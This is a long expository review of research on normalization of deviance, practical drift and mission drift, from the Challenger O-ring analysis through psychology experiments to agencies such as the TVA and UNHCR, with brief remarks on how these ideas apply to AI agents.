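The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), asked what someone could have predicted from the flights before Challenger's last. They had data from 23 launches, including the undamaged flights that the managers had left out. They fitted a logistic regression, which treats the log odds of damage as a straight line in temperature:

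log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × temperature.

A negative *b* means that cold makes damage more likely, and they found strong evidence that it did. They estimated at least a 13% risk that a field joint would fail catastrophically at 31°F, the launch temperature they used. Waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced the estimate to about 2%.

The 13% estimate can exceed the upper bound of 11.7% because the bound applies only to launches like the earlier ones. The estimate extends the fitted line a long way, to 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data, so the statisticians also calculated its uncertainty and got a median of at least 13% and a mean of at least 16%. All of these figures are far higher than 1 in 100,000, which matters more than the exact number.

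The analysis benefited less from hindsight than one might suspect, because it used only data from before the launch, and Boisjoly had already raised the issue of temperature the night before. A National Academies review of how NASA ranked its critical parts included a similar example, which applied trend analysis and risk assessment to the O-rings.

In *Challenger*, a statistics handout that reprints the introduction to the 1989 paper, Cherry notes that the managers' plot of damaged flights was U-shaped because the flight at 75°F had two damaged O-rings. Cherry wonders whether the managers would have reached the right answer from the same faulty plot if only one O-ring had been damaged on that flight.

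### A moving reference point

Overconfidence explains why people keep accepting a given amount of damage, but not why that amount grows. One explanation for the growth is that people compare each new deviation with the last one they accepted rather than with the original standard.

Let L be the original limit, and suppose reviewers will approve anything up to 10% worse than the last case they approved. If every approval is at the maximum, the accepted level after *n* approvals is L × 1.1ⁿ. After ten approvals it is about 2.6 times L, although none of the ten decisions looks large. Reviewers who always compared with L would never get past 1.1 times L. Reviewers who compared with the average of L and everything accepted since would reach about 1.33 times L after ten approvals. The drift is slower when reviewers give the old standard more weight in the comparison.

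Suppose that the part breaks at three times L. It survives the eleventh acceptance, which allows 2.85 times L, but breaks after the twelfth, which allows 3.14 times L. The eleven successes provided no information about where the part would break, but each made the next request easier to grant.

The O-ring history only partly fits this model. The reference point moved, but not always in small steps. On flight 51-B, the nozzle ring eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum, and NASA kept flying. The engineers attributed the erosion to a weak leak check, and that explanation made the deviation acceptable, just as a small step size does in the calculation. Small steps probably make drift easier without being necessary for it.

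### Trimming the margin

The calculation does not explain why anyone would keep asking for another 10%. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, attribute this to the different responsibilities of engineers and managers, who pursue partly inconsistent goals while both try to learn from experience. As successes accumulate, people get used to the current level of risk and become more confident of the next success. A safety margin that nobody has needed then looks like waste, and managers trim it, which Starbuck and Milliken call fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowers the real chance of success while the perceived chance rises, and they argue that it continues until a serious failure.

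A made-up example shows how long this can go on. Suppose the risk of loss starts at 1 in 1,000 per flight, and after every ten safe flights managers cut costs in a way that doubles the risk. By flights 41 to 50 the risk is sixteen times what it was at the start, yet there is a 73% chance that all fifty flights return safely. A manager who counts only losses would therefore usually see a perfect record up to that point. If the doubling continues, the chance of completing 70 flights without a loss is 27%.

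### Pressure toward a boundary nobody sees

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) models how practice can drift without anyone drawing a conclusion from past success. People have a good deal of freedom in how they do their work, within three limits. The company fails if they spend too much, they can't keep up if the work is too heavy, and there may be an accident if they go beyond safe practice. Within these limits they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers push them away from the economic limit, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from the workload limit. Under both pressures, practice is very likely to migrate toward the limit of safety.

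People notice costs and effort every day, but they may get no warning that they are near the safety limit until they cross it. Backup safeguards make the limit even harder to notice. Suppose two independent safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, so that both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If a crew stops using one of them, the risk rises a hundredfold, but there is still a 79% chance that the next 24 operations will have no accident.

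The limit for one person also depends on what other people have done. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different departments and organizations had made separate decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, docking and crew schedules. Each was trying to be cost-effective in their own area, and none could see how the decisions combined.

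This kind of migration need not meet the four-part test. A crew can gradually get faster and sloppier without noticing a departure from the standard, let alone accepting one. Rasmussen's model is therefore broader than normalization of deviance, which applies only when people notice the departure.

The model leads to practical predictions that can be tested. If engineers widen a safety margin, Rasmussen expects people to use up the extra room, as drivers may when they get anti-lock brakes. He also expects a safety campaign to work only while it continues. He thinks it is more promising to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it.

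### Nuclear plants under financial pressure

Data on US nuclear plants allow a check of Rasmussen's model that doesn't begin with a disaster. In *On the Edge*, Marcus and Nichols (1999) review statistical studies of the industry and measure drift by "significant events", a regulator's category that includes degraded safety equipment, complicated shutdowns and unplanned releases of radioactivity. Among 74 plants from 1980 to 1985, a low return on the owner's assets tended to precede more of these events, as the model predicts. The study had many variables for so few plants, and Marcus and Nichols advise caution.

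Plants with more events also had more violations, and plants with more major violations produced less power. Plants on the regulator's watch list responded to these warnings by increasing their spending on operations and maintenance by 77% between 1985 and 1989, compared with 36% at other plants. Significant events across the industry declined from 1985 to 1988, and no US plant had a major accident in those years. Drift toward danger can therefore stop before a disaster, contrary to what Starbuck and Milliken's work suggests.

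A defender of their view could reply that the industry had already had its serious failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979. Regulation also accounted for more than half of the growth in spending from 1974 to 1989. So the reversal doesn't show that plants correct themselves when left alone.

Marcus and Nichols also interviewed 24 managers at two plants, one with an outstanding safety record and one with a troubled history. Before its budget was cut, the outstanding plant examined all major components every five years and did extra maintenance even when a supplier said there was no need. The troubled plant had no preventive maintenance program of its own, which was one reason it missed severe damage to a reactor. After the cuts, the outstanding plant began to deal with problems after they appeared, as the troubled plant did. The comparison rests on managers' recollections, but it suggests that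 good habits depend on spare staff and money.

### Local practice and written rules

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and controllers in an AWACS radar plane were responsible for both flights. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributed the accident to practical drift, which he defined as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

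ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* summarizes Snook's four-stage model. First, planners write rules for units that depend closely on each other. Once the operation begins, the units rarely need each other, though they still follow the rules. Then they start adapting the rules to their own tasks, which causes no trouble while they work apart. Finally, something brings them together, and their separate habits conflict.

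Leveson, Allen and Storey describe several such habits in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents*. The written orders kept allied aircraft out of the no-fly zone until fighters had checked it. The helicopters had an official exception because they flew in so often, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. Helicopter crews were supposed to change their identification code on entering the zone, but didn't know the zone had a separate code. The helicopters' flight schedules reached the F-16 pilots, whose squadron leader had gone out of his way to get them, but not the F-15 pilots. No one from the helicopter detachment had attended the weekly Air Force scheduling meeting for three or four months.

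The AWACS controller responsible for aircraft on their way to the zone was supposed to hand them over to another controller when they entered it. The AWACS crews also had a habit of skipping this step for helicopters, which usually stayed just inside the border. On the day of the accident, the helicopters flew deep into the zone.

Snook attributes the missing handover to a broken computer terminal that interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues disagree, because the crews normally skipped the handover even when the controllers sat side by side. This correction gives local habit a larger part in the accident. But Leveson and colleagues also found that nobody had written a handover procedure for helicopters, so the crews were partly filling a gap in the rules. The mismatch on the day is well documented, but they say only that the habit had "probably" evolved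 over time, so the slow drift that supposedly produced the mismatch is largely an inference.

### Drift without a broken part

In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker applies the idea much more widely and considers "drift into failure" a large part of the risk that remains in otherwise very safe systems. Dekker uses the example of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a jackscrew in its tail failed. An investigator can identify the broken screw, but in Dekker's view this doesn't explain how competent people, making small everyday decisions with limited resources, reached the point where it could break.

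*Drifting into failure* (Pruchnicki and Dekker, 2013) connects drift to the older idea of an incubation period, during which norms shift, safety margins erode and risk grows without anyone recognizing it. That makes Dekker's model harder to test than the others, since most workplaces have some history of small compromises.

The models differ in what they assume about the people involved, and the same assumptions would need checking in an AI agent.

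| Model | What people remember | What they want | What they see of the danger | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving reference point | The last accepted case | Approval for the next case | Only the size of the latest step | People judge the same departure alike, whatever they accepted before |
| Starbuck and Milliken | A run of successes | Savings, alongside safety | An estimate that success has biased | Managers keep or restore margins during a long safe run |
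| Rasmussen | Nothing in particular | Lower cost and less effort | Very little until they cross the limit | Practice stays put as pressure rises |
| Snook | What works in their own unit | To get their own task done | Their own unit, with others assumed to follow the rules | Units that rarely meet keep to the rules as well as units that often do |
| Dekker | Local habits and norms | Several conflicting goals | Their own small decisions | Accidents are no more likely where small compromises have accumulated |

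Replacing the staff could help distinguish some of these models. If people drift because they remember past successes, newcomers should be more careful. If Rasmussen is right, newcomers under the same pressures should drift too. If drift comes from a moving reference point, whether newcomers drift should depend on whether they read the old decisions and treat them as precedents. NASA changed its shuttle managers after 1986 but kept accepting foam strikes, which is evidence against personal memory as the whole explanation. We can't tell from this case whether pressure or precedent was responsible, because both remained.

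### Reading drift into any accident

Rasmussen observes that people practically never follow work rules to the letter. Civil servants can even strike by "working to rule", doing exactly what their instructions require. So after any accident, investigators will easily find someone who broke a rule. This means they can probably always find a history of drift as well.

Dekker acknowledged in 2004 that work that ends safely may involve as many departures from procedure as work that ends in an accident, according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online overview of these models. The overview also cites the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who argues that the usual result of variation in how people work is a "drift to success", as they learn to handle situations that the rule writers didn't foresee.

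Suppose 90% of organizations that had accidents had loosened their practices beforehand, but so had 90% of comparable organizations that had no accidents. An investigator who found loosened practices would then learn nothing about the risk of an accident. If the figure for organizations without accidents were 45%, the same finding would double the estimated odds of an accident. Accident investigations provide only the figure for organizations that had accidents.

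Other critics reject the concept of drift itself. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) objects that such explanations treat a predefined decision as the rational and optimal one, then count what people actually did as a violation of it. A polemical blog post, *Fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, attacks a case study of the 2010 Pike River mine disaster for assuming drift and then fitting the event to it.

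These objections are serious for Dekker's broad version and for the parts of Snook's explanation that work backward from the day of the accident. They have less force against the moving reference point at NASA, because dated documents recorded what engineers accepted before anyone knew the outcome. The nuclear studies also avoid the problem, since they counted events at plants that never had a disaster. But they measured movement toward danger, and a plant can have more equipment failures without anyone having lowered a standard. Testing the moving standard directly would require giving people the same departure from a standard after different histories and comparing what they accept.

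## Experiments and field reviews on people

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, came close to running that test. They showed 76 people, most of them students, photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money the jar held. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true value. The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to about $14 in round 11. The other group's estimates rose by about 40 cents a round, passed the 10% limit in round 4 and reached $14 in round 11. For the last six rounds, both groups judged the same estimates.

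Over those rounds, the gradual group approved 52% of the estimates and the sudden group 24%. In round 11 alone, they approved 26% and 3%. Both groups had the same small financial incentive to approve. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents, while the risk of a $5 fine, with a 10% chance of a check, cost 50 cents on average. The sudden group's approval rate rose to 37% by the last round.

In a second experiment, 74 people judged twelve rounds and then made four estimates of their own, with payment for accuracy. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the sudden group's $10.23, so the gradual increase seems to have changed how much money some people thought was in the jar. Gino and Bazerman argue that people partly fail to notice slow erosion. If so, the experiment fits Rasmussen's model better than it fits normalization of deviance, which requires people to notice the departure.

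### Whether the jar results hold

The paper's findings probably don't hold up. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. It did not confirm the original result, and Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to his entry, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

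The paper also reports an incorrect chi-squared statistic for the approval rates in the second experiment (43% against 12%). It gives 24.10 from 200 decisions, but 74 people making two decisions each produce only 148. Entering the percentages as though each group had made exactly 100 decisions gives 24.10. The real counts give about 17.8, which still indicates a big difference between the groups, so this looks like a slip that did not change the conclusion.

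Other papers by Gino have much more serious problems. In 2023, on their blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons published what they describe as evidence of fraud in four articles she co-wrote. All four have been retracted. A Harvard committee had already examined five allegations against her. In *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino*, Amabile, Kaplan and Cole (2023) concluded that she had committed research misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in all five cases, although they were not unanimous on one. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

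Gino denies the allegations and sued Harvard. On November 2, 2026, a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims but did not decide whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked the judge to reconsider one claim, and Harvard's defamation counterclaim is pending.

The papers in the Harvard case date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*. The university's findings therefore do not cover the 2009 jar paper. Data Colada wrote in 2023 that they believed many more of her papers, "perhaps dozens", contained fake data, but that general suspicion does not show that this one does. The failed replication is reason enough to set the jar results aside. The idea of a moving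 reference point loses important evidence as a result, because few other experiments present people with the same departure after different histories.

### Small offences and larger ones

*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people's own misconduct grows. Participants worked on problems over several rounds and reported their own scores. In the gradual condition, the reward per problem rose in steps from 25 cents to $2.50, so the temptation to cheat began small. In an abrupt condition, the $2.50 reward arrived all at once. Participants threw away their worksheets before leaving, but a hidden code let the researchers match each worksheet to the answers that person had claimed.

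People in the gradual condition cheated at double the rate of the others, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. The researchers' explanation is that a small offence is easy to justify, and each justification makes the next one easier. They could weaken the effect by putting people in a "prevention focus", a vigilant frame of mind in which they concentrate on avoiding mistakes. (Gino was not an author, though the idea of using prevention focus draws partly on a 2011 paper that she co-wrote.)

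Köbis and colleagues got the opposite result in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017). In four experiments built around a bribery game, people were more likely to commit a severe act of corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they had already committed minor acts. One possible reason is that people have to justify a single large offence only once, while a series of small ones keeps reminding them of what they are doing. Gradual temptation therefore doesn't reliably produce more misconduct than sudden temptation.

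Garrett and colleagues, in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016), tested whether lying grows when the temptation stays constant. Eighty people advised an unseen partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies. In some rounds, the adviser gained and the partner lost if the partner guessed too high. Advisers exaggerated a little at first in these rounds, then more as the rounds went by. When only the partner stood to gain, their exaggeration didn't grow.

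Twenty-five of the participants did the task in a brain scanner. The amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded most strongly early on and less as the lies continued. A sharper drop from one lie to the next predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the following decision. That fits the idea that discomfort limits lying and that repetition reduces the discomfort, but this is a correlation in 25 people, so it doesn't establish that the weaker response caused the bigger lies.

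No independent laboratory seems to have published a direct replication of the Welsh experiments or the Garrett experiment, so both deserve some caution. Dan Ariely, one of Garrett's co-authors, also wrote a 2002 study of deadlines with Klaus Wertenbroch. In August and September 2026, Data Colada published what it calls evidence of fraud in that study. Those posts do not concern the Garrett experiment on lying.

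Even if these findings are right, they are less direct evidence about normalization than they seem. A participant who exaggerates more in round 50 than in round 5 may still know what honesty requires. Nobody has shown that participants' standards change along with their behaviour. At Thiokol, by contrast, the engineers' sincere view of what was safe kept changing, and for the most part they were not cheating.

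### Near misses

The near-miss experiments are a closer match because they don't require anyone to be dishonest. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked people, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed.

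Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to keep driving when bad weather threatened. Everyone received the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

The researchers distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and it was the felt risk that fell. A safe flight gave NASA's engineers at least some evidence about an unknown risk, but participants in the rover task already had the failure data. Someone who took those figures at face value had no reason to change them because a few earlier drives had ended well. (Someone who distrusted the figures could reasonably have adjusted them a little.)

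People take fewer precautions after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not occur, and more if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. If a hurricane passes and your house is untouched, you may feel safe. If the same hurricane drops a tree on your neighbour's empty car, it is easier to imagine someone sitting in it. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a house, booking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

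In related work on flooding and hurricanes, even risk professionals behaved less protectively after near misses, as did members of the public, according to Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. But individuals differ in how they interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that measures how readily a person reads near misses as resilient or vulnerable. Scores predicted how people responded to a near-miss disaster scenario.

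An eroded O-ring that still sealed can be read as evidence of either resilience or vulnerability. Thiokol's laboratory test of a damaged ring encouraged the resilient reading, because it shifted attention from the hot gas that had reached the ring to the ring's remaining safety margin. The experiments suggest that presenting the same damage differently might have led to a different decision. They can't show that it would have, because NASA's managers were under schedule pressure that the participants didn't face.

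Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina after people there had prepared for it. The researchers found no "cry wolf" effect when the second, Fran, approached. A false alarm differs from a lucky escape, though, because people who evacuate have not learned that ignoring the warning is safe.

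Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied organizations instead of individuals. They analysed US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that the airlines improved after accidents and after near misses whose dangers were obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of danger. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* warns that near misses "may masquerade as success". The airline study supports the distinction between vulnerable and resilient near misses, and shows that organizations sometimes learn from near misses, not only from accidents.

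The near-miss effect has appeared across several tasks and populations, so it is better supported than the findings of the jar experiments. But most of the tests of it come from the same small group of collaborators, and many use imagined scenarios. A large replication by outside researchers would be more useful than testing the effect on another hazard.

### When a category widens

Every experiment so far has looked for loosening, but *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari et al., 2018) found the reverse. Participants saw a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each one was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6% during the series. As blue dots became rare, these participants widened their category of "blue" to include dots they had earlier called purple.

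The same thing happened with more consequential judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people saw neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, people acting as reviewers rejected proposals they would have approved before. Neither warning participants about the shift nor paying them to be consistent prevented it.

A safety inspector who behaved like this would become stricter as a factory improved, because minor faults would start to look serious once the serious ones had gone. So human standards can also tighten, at least in judgments of this kind.

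But the experiments also suggest that the same mechanism could loosen a standard. Suppose an inspector flags the worst tenth of the items on the bench. If quality falls, items that would once have been flagged now pass because so many others are worse. Rising quality has the opposite effect. When Levari and colleagues increased the share of blue dots in one of their studies, participants' idea of blue narrowed. The standard for the shuttle's nozzle rings may have loosened in this way once erosion had become routine.

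Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu and colleagues, in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (2021), reproduced the widening when participants got no feedback. When participants learned after each dot whether they had been right, they became less willing to call a doubtful dot blue as blue dots became rare. This agrees with much earlier research on visual search, where people miss more targets when targets are scarce. People who watch for rare dangers and keep hearing that their last alarm was false may likewise miss more real ones. Which way a standard moves therefore depends on how common the problem is and on what people hear about their earlier judgments.

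### Thirty-three studies from high-risk industries

Workplaces have features that dot tasks lack, and the evidence on those features is mostly qualitative. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) searched four databases for research on the subject in high-risk industries and kept 33 papers. They used directed content analysis, in which researchers sort passages of text into categories drawn from existing theory, adding or revising categories as they go. They then used the results to build a preliminary framework of how the factors involved interact.

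The main recurring factors were production pressure, organizational culture, the normalization of risk and a lack of negative consequences. The last is what one would expect from the near-miss experiments. The review also describes the work setting, in which crews have output targets and colleagues who already take shortcuts, whereas the rover experiment involved only one person and a weather forecast.

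Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, report that the review by Sedlar and colleagues found consistent evidence of normalization of deviance in every sector it covered, including oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They take this as a sign that the dynamics are structural to organizations that manage risk under competitive pressure. The review can't support a conclusion that broad, because Sedlar and colleagues searched for papers about normalization of deviance and so were likely to find evidence of it. Researchers who looked for it in a sector and found nothing might not have published a paper.

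The method of analysis has a similar limit. It is a poor way to discover that the theory is wrong, because researchers who start with a category called "production pressure" are likely to find passages that belong in it. The shared categories are still a reasonable way to organize scattered accounts, and they make it possible to compare a hospital with an oil rig.

The 33 papers also cannot show how common normalization is. To estimate that, researchers would need to follow a sample of crews, record each departure from a rule, and count how many became standard practice and how many were corrected. A detailed account of one crew that normalized a shortcut is compatible with almost any rate. Barkett and colleagues recognize this limit in their case studies of disasters, which they say "establish how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure".

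### One person and a fixed rule

Most of the experiments isolate one person's judgment for an hour or less. This lets researchers change one thing and see what follows, but it also makes the experiments only partly comparable to NASA. Nobody in the jar experiment faced a launch date, had read ten years of earlier approvals, or had a superior who wanted the estimate approved.

The rule was also fixed. Every approver in the jar experiment, from round 1 to round 16, signed the same statement about 10%, whereas NASA kept revising what it would accept. The experiments can test whether people accept a departure from the rule, but they mostly cannot test the fourth condition, that the accepted level becomes the standard for the next decision. Testing that would require participants to set the limit for the next participants.

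In *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition Through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture* (1961), Jacobs and Campbell put small groups in a dark room and had them estimate how far a point of light moved. The light was stationary, but it seems to move in the dark. The researchers planted confederates who gave greatly inflated estimates, then replaced the members of the group one at a time. The inflated estimates persisted for several generations of newcomers after the confederates had left, before fading back to what people would have said without them.

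Lynne Zucker, in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (1977), used the same illusion but varied how she described the setting. Participants passed on the inflated estimate more faithfully when they believed they were in an organization, especially if the previous person appeared to hold an office in it. An organizational setting and formal offices, which most experiments leave out, may therefore help make a shifted standard last. However, the illusion gives people almost nothing else to judge by, whereas engineers can measure a damaged O-ring and, if they think to, compare it with the original design on file.

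## Studies of agencies that moved away from their mandate

An organization's aims usually change over years, and the change depends on budgets, allies and careers, so researchers can't reproduce mission drift in a laboratory. They have instead studied public agencies, charities and international organizations. Political scientists have also modelled how a delegate can shift a policy away from what the people who set it intended.

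The case studies describe four ways an agency can move away from its mandate. Its staff may come to treat following the rules as the agency's purpose. The agency may also adapt to suit the groups it depends on, take up a new goal after achieving the old one, or expand its job because of how its own experts define that job.

### Rules that become the purpose

In 1927 Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot, declared that he intended to become an American citizen. The law required five years of continuous residence. Balchen then joined Admiral Richard Byrd's expedition to Antarctica, where he piloted the flight over the South Pole. He had travelled on a ship under the American flag and lived at an American base called Little America, but the bureau of naturalization ruled that he had been out of the country. It explained that treating Little America as American soil would have meant deciding an international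 question outside its authority.

Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, explains the "displacement of goals", which he first described in a 1940 essay. An office that handles many cases needs staff who respond reliably, so it instils more devotion to the rules than the work strictly needs, as a margin of safety. The staff then come to treat the rules as absolute rather than as serving a purpose. When a case comes up that nobody foresaw when the rule was written, following the rule defeats its purpose, and the staff seldom fully realize this. Promotion by seniority and guaranteed pensions strengthen the effect by rewarding conformity. Merton doubts that self-interest is the main cause and puts more weight on officials' pride in their craft.

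This is nearly the reverse of normalization of deviance. NASA's engineers accepted too many departures from what they had expected, whereas the naturalization bureau refused even a harmless one. Stricter rules might have helped at NASA but would have made the bureau worse. Merton's essay is a theory with illustrations, though, and one absurd ruling doesn't show that the rule was bad. Officials with more discretion might have treated less famous applicants unfairly.

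Means can also replace ends where nobody is especially rigid. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, an article from 1999, describe how the United Nations came to treat elections as the sign that a mission in a war-torn country had succeeded. Officials went on to hold elections even where the evidence suggested that it was too early, and often admitted as much. In Bosnia the voting ratified the ethnic cleansing that outside powers had intervened to prevent. (An AI agent that keeps pursuing a temporary goal after the reason for it has gone would be a close parallel.)

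### Support from local allies

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor region of the American South. Its leaders promised to work through the valley's existing institutions instead of imposing plans from Washington. In farming, this meant working with the land-grant colleges, state institutions that ran the local advice service for farmers. Harcourt Morgan, one of the TVA's three directors, took primary responsibility for agriculture. He was president of the University of Tennessee and had been its dean of agriculture, according to Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA*.

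The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the arrangement in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He called it co-optation, meaning that an organization brings outsiders into its leadership to head off threats to its stability or existence. The TVA had powerful enemies, above all the private electricity companies, and the colleges and their allies among the farmers could defend it. In return, they gained control of its farm programme, which Selznick found came to favour better-off farmers. The TVA also failed to back other New Deal agencies it might have been expected to support, such as the Farm Security Administration, which helped poor and tenant farmers, and it gave up an early policy of keeping a protective strip of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

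The electricity programme survived, so the TVA had in effect compromised one part of its mandate to protect another. That may have been sensible, since the TVA could not have helped any farmers if Congress had abolished it. The case looks like drift because the TVA went on describing the arrangement as grass-roots democracy, which made the compromise hard for outsiders to see.

*Power Plays* (SUNY Press), a later study that re-examines Selznick's book, offers another interpretation. It explains the TVA's early development through New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination", which gives open struggles for power a larger role than gradual adaptation would suggest.

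### After the goal is met

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis achieved its purpose more completely than most organizations do. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and its volunteers collected small donations across the United States in a campaign called the March of Dimes. The money helped pay for Jonas Salk's vaccine, which a large trial showed to be effective in 1955.

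David Sills studied the foundation and its volunteers as this was happening, and published *The Volunteers* in 1957. He expected the foundation to look for a new goal instead of closing, because it had a national network of local chapters, experienced fundraisers and members who valued the work for its own sake. He called this kind of change the succession of goals. In 1958 the foundation announced that it would take on birth defects and arthritis. Most case studies explain a change of purpose after it has occurred, so a correct forecast is more useful than another such explanation, although it is only one forecast.

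The Townsend movement, which campaigned in the 1930s for generous old-age pensions, coped less well with losing its purpose after Congress created Social Security. Sheldon Messinger, who studied its decline in 1955, found that its leaders kept it alive partly by selling vitamins and other products to members. Both organizations outlasted their original aims, but only the foundation's new work resembled its old work. In each case people wanted to preserve jobs, friendships and a structure they had built. An AI agent may have no such institutional interests.

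### Experts who enlarge the job

Barnett and Finnemore describe organizations that expand without needing allies, as the TVA did, or something to do, as the polio foundation did. Governments create an international organization and write its mission, so at the start it has no other aims. Anyone who treats it as a delegate with its own preferences therefore has to explain where those preferences come from. Many officials of NATO and of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organizations, which is evidence against the popular explanation that officials want bigger budgets and more territory.

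Barnett and Finnemore instead attribute mission drift to officials' expertise. Officials define terms such as "development", "refugee" and "security", and these definitions determine which problems they are responsible for. When security meant protection from invading armies, the UN had little reason to involve itself in a country's courts or rivers. Officials of several international organizations then argued that security also covered human rights and the environment, which gave them grounds to intervene almost anywhere.

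A single task can grow in the same way. The UN and the European Union began training police in non-Western countries to support democracy. Professional police need judges and prisons, judges need trained lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law. Each step is hard to oppose because the previous one depends on it, so an organization that set out to train police ends up helping to rebuild a legal system.

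Realists in international relations could reply that powerful states like these definitions and the organizations merely do what those states want. Barnett and Finnemore accept that this is sometimes true, but they object to assuming it and want researchers to trace where each policy came from.

Barnett and Finnemore's best example is the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, which used to insist that refugees should return home only if the return was safe and voluntary. Before 1980 it considered return one of three lasting solutions, alongside settlement in the country of refuge or in a third country. Since then, according to many commentators, it has steadily lowered the barriers to return and has weighed refugees' rights against goals such as peace-building. Involuntary returns became more frequent. Barnett and Finnemore call this normalization of deviance, and add that staff turnover can leave later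 officials unaware that a practice was once considered risky.

The case seems to meet the four-part test. There was a standard, and UNHCR's legal specialists noticed departures from it and objected. The agency accepted the departures, then wrote the lower standard into its manuals. However, some of the evidence comes from resolutions by UNHCR's Executive Committee, whose members are governments, and governments that host refugees often want them to leave. If the committee wanted the barriers lowered, the agency was failing refugees but obeying the states that oversee it. Barnett and Finnemore present the case as an illustration, and say they knew of no earlier study of normalization of deviance in international organizations.

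### Drift that nobody can undo

In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast study bureaucratic drift, in which an agency moves policy away from the deal that lawmakers struck when they passed the law. They show that drift can persist even if the people in charge are fully aware of it.

In a one-dimensional example, each policy is a number, and higher numbers mean stricter pollution control. Two lawmakers must agree on any law. One wants 2, the other wants 6, and each wants the outcome to be as close to their own number as possible. They compromise on 4 and give the job of carrying it out to an agency that would prefer 7.

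The agency implements a policy at 6. The lawmaker at 2 proposes a law to restore 4, but the lawmaker at 6 now has the policy they wanted and refuses. Since both must agree to any new law, the policy stays at 6.

The agency does not gain by going all the way to 7, because both lawmakers would then prefer some lower number. The lawmaker at 6 is one unit away from 7 and so would accept anything between 5 and 7, as would the lawmaker at 2. Neither has a reason to choose a number above 6, so the new law would land between 5 and 6. It would not return to 4, because the lawmaker at 6 prefers 7 to 4.

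| Policy the agency implements | New laws that both lawmakers would accept |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 6 | None |
| 7 | Between 5 and 6 |
| 9 | Between 3 and 6 |

The lawmakers can restore the original deal only if the agency moves policy to 8 or beyond. An agency that wants 7, or even 100, therefore does best by setting policy at 6. In this model, the distance between the lawmakers' positions limits the drift. If they had wanted 3.5 and 4.5, they would still have compromised on 4, but the agency could have moved policy only to 4.5.

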